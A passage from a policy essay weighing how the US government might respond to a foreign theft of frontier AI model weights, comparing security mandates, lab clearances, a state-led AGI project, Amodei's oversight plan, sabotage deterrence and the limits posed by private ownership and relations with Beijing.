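The mildest plans would make better security compulsory. CNAS (2025) recommended working with the private sector to raise the security requirements for labs and data centers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) urged the government to use its own capabilities and legal authorities against theft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more ambitious. Under that plan, the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies and other federal bodies would sort models into hazard levels within six months. Each higher level would require stronger safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. Because the levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, supporters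 of the plan could use a theft to push for rules that go well beyond preventing theft.

Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, argues that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for thinking about hard policy choices. After a theft, Congress might give the NSA or the Pentagon control over labs because espionage was the immediate problem, without deciding whether those agencies should also judge a model's other dangers.

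*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, an office where several agencies would pool their intelligence. This would be the easiest new body to create, because the agencies could keep their powers and budgets. Zegart would expect it to be weak for the same reason.

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about its security before the company fired him. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) proposes security clearances for lab staff, strict limits on who knows what, and data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Clearances would be especially disruptive because they normally require American citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had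 earned them in the United States. Some researchers left without clearances could move to China and take the labs' secrets with them.

Aschenbrenner also predicts that the government will end up running the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. The labs would become contractors, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The best argument for this is that no developer is likely to withstand a determined state without the government's help. But the government's security record is poor. The NSA lost its hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers, and hackers took millions of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management. Putting every leading model in one government facility would make theft harder, but it would also make a successful theft much more rewarding.

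In June, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a version of Aschenbrenner's idea as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer prepare strategies to protect weights from foreign states and consider borrowing from the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data. The officer would also assess the value of a centralized, highly secure project, led by the Pentagon, to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human experts in most fields. The officer would run war games on AI crises and report to Congress within 180 days.

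Most of this is study and planning, so it would not reorganize much by itself. Members of Congress offer many amendments that never become law. But after a theft, they could reintroduce Harrigan's text with "assess the value of" changed to "establish", and Congress has passed reforms of this kind in the annual defense bill before.

Nuclear secrecy appeals to lawmakers because they know it partly worked for the bomb. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the government paid for the bomb, owned it and was its only customer. More than a billion people use AI models, and a company cannot easily make its main product a state secret while selling it.

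In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan that addresses the danger of the models more than their theft. He called for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The plan would be a large reorganization, and it would also be useful against spies, because any agency that could block training could refuse to let a company train a new model until it had secured the last one.

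A weight theft could help or hurt Amodei's plan. It would support the case for inspectors, but it would also shrink the American lead that makes waiting possible. If the lead is only three to six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days uses up a large part of it. In a personal blog post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) worries that the theft of an AI that can do research would leave the labs no lead to use for safety work. Opponents of a slowdown would demand that the labs speed up to win the lead back.

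### Retaliation and sabotage

Some plans target the state that steals the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers will deter one another from using AI to seize dominance because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would start by spying, then covertly attack a rival's training runs. If those attacks failed, it could openly attack power supplies or bomb data centers.

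The strategy is meant to stop a rival from building an overwhelming AI system, not to punish a theft. It could still appeal to a president who had just learned that China was running an American model, particularly if intelligence agencies knew which data center held it. But two terabytes of weights are easy to copy, and destroying one data center would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. Sabotage makes more sense against the next training run than against the stolen model. China could also retaliate against American data centers, and the United States has more AI data centers to lose.

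Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because China would see it as a bid for dominance and try to spy on or sabotage it. Someone who accepts their reasoning should be wary of Aschenbrenner's plan even after a theft, when the plan would be most popular.

Retaliation would not count as a reorganization, because the military already has a cyber command, and since 2018 Congress has treated clandestine military operations in cyberspace as an ordinary military activity. Retaliation might make a reorganization less likely, because a president who has visibly hit back can claim to have dealt with the problem, and what Kingdon calls the policy window would then close.

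### What each plan would require

| Plan | Some supporters | Step needed | Would it be a reorganization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards and inspections | CNAS, IAPS | A law, or contract terms for companies that supply the military | Yes, if an agency gains power to enforce them on all labs |
| Threat fusion center | Hersman | A presidential order | Yes, but a small one |
| Clearances for lab staff | Aschenbrenner | Contract terms, or a law to cover unwilling labs | Only if an agency gains power to require them |
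| State-led project | Aschenbrenner; Harrigan wants a study | A law and a very large budget | Yes, the largest of these |
| Evaluators in labs, power to block training | Amodei | A law | Yes |
| Sabotage of the thief's AI projects | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A presidential decision | No |

The president could act within days on anything that needs only an order. An order could bring back Biden's requirement that labs report how they protect their weights, though the companies might challenge it in court. The Pentagon could also act quickly through its contracts. In May, according to the White House, it agreed to put the models of eight leading AI companies on its classified networks, and it could demand better security from them as a condition of future business.

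Congress would move more slowly and would probably start with smaller measures. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. After a theft, the bill's sponsors could make the guidance mandatory. That would give the Pentagon more power over its contractors but would not affect a lab with no military contracts.

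A more dramatic proposal, Ogles (2026), is an amendment that would create a Cyber Force, housed under the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime like the Coast Guard. A weight theft would be a poor reason to create one, since a uniformed cyber service would not by itself be able to enter a private lab. Kingdon's theory suggests that supporters of the proposal would use the theft to argue for it anyway.

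### When the victim is a private company

The chief difference from the Ames case or the nuclear laboratories is that a company would have lost the weights, so much of the blame would fall on it. Harjas already calls the labs "extremely insecure". Shareholders and state attorneys general could sue. California took four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Congress usually takes longer than that to write a law. A lawsuit or a fine can satisfy the demand that someone be held accountable without changing any federal agency.

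The government's response would also depend on which company lost the weights. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during the dispute over military uses of Claude. If Anthropic were the victim, officials could cite the theft as proof that they were right about the company, and cutting it off from government work would be easier than building a new agency.

Private ownership also limits what a president can do alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. A president who tried to take over a lab after a theft would face the same objection, with a weaker emergency as justification. Even if Congress authorized the takeover, the government would have to pay the owners, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first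 day of trading.

Failures at private companies sometimes reorganize the government, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress took less than eight months to create a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, although a second scandal, at WorldCom, helped. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, President Carter gave the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more power, and the industry set up its own inspection body. In each case the failure had harmed or frightened outsiders, and a federal regulator already existed to build on. AI labs have no such regulator, and how much a weight theft frightened outsiders would depend on whether they believed the thief might use the model against them.

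Supporters of reform would reply that the government deserves much of the blame. No company can be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service's top-priority operation on its own, just as no oil company is expected to shoot down bombers. Officials knew about the danger, and the administration had revoked the order that made labs report their security measures. Critics would immediately quote its June order, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. If the stolen model also ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, the theft would be a military loss as well as a commercial one.

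This reply is fair, and it would probably persuade some members of Congress, especially the president's opponents. But it is less useful politically than blaming a failing agency, because Congress can reorganize an agency without taking power from a company. Blaming the government for having no power over the labs implies that it should have more, which is the argument the companies' lobbyists and the administration's advisers are best prepared to fight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has already called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies that asked for them.

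Some labs might not resist a federal security standard. A company that had just lost its weights could prefer one to years of lawsuits over what it should have done, since meeting the standard would give it a defense. It would also have less reason to fear falling behind if its competitors had to follow the same rules. Industry opposition would therefore be a weaker obstacle than the telephone carriers' opposition was after Salt Typhoon, at least for security rules.

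### Beijing as a reason for restraint

The president might not want a confrontation with China. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions over the theft of American companies' secrets, but withheld them and agreed with Xi Jinping that neither government would steal such secrets for commercial gain. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to protect a trade truce. A president could likewise forgo sanctions over a weight theft discovered before a summit, or while China was threatening to cut off exports of rare earth metals.

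This restraint would mostly affect punishment. Even if Congress passed H.R. 8283, the bill against distillation, the president could sign it and leave its sanctions unused. Restraint could also slow reform at home, because a president who plays down a theft to protect a trade deal cannot easily cite that theft to demand new powers over the labs. But securing the labs requires nothing from Beijing and gives it little to complain about, so an administration that had ruled out sanctions might turn to lab security as the one response still available.
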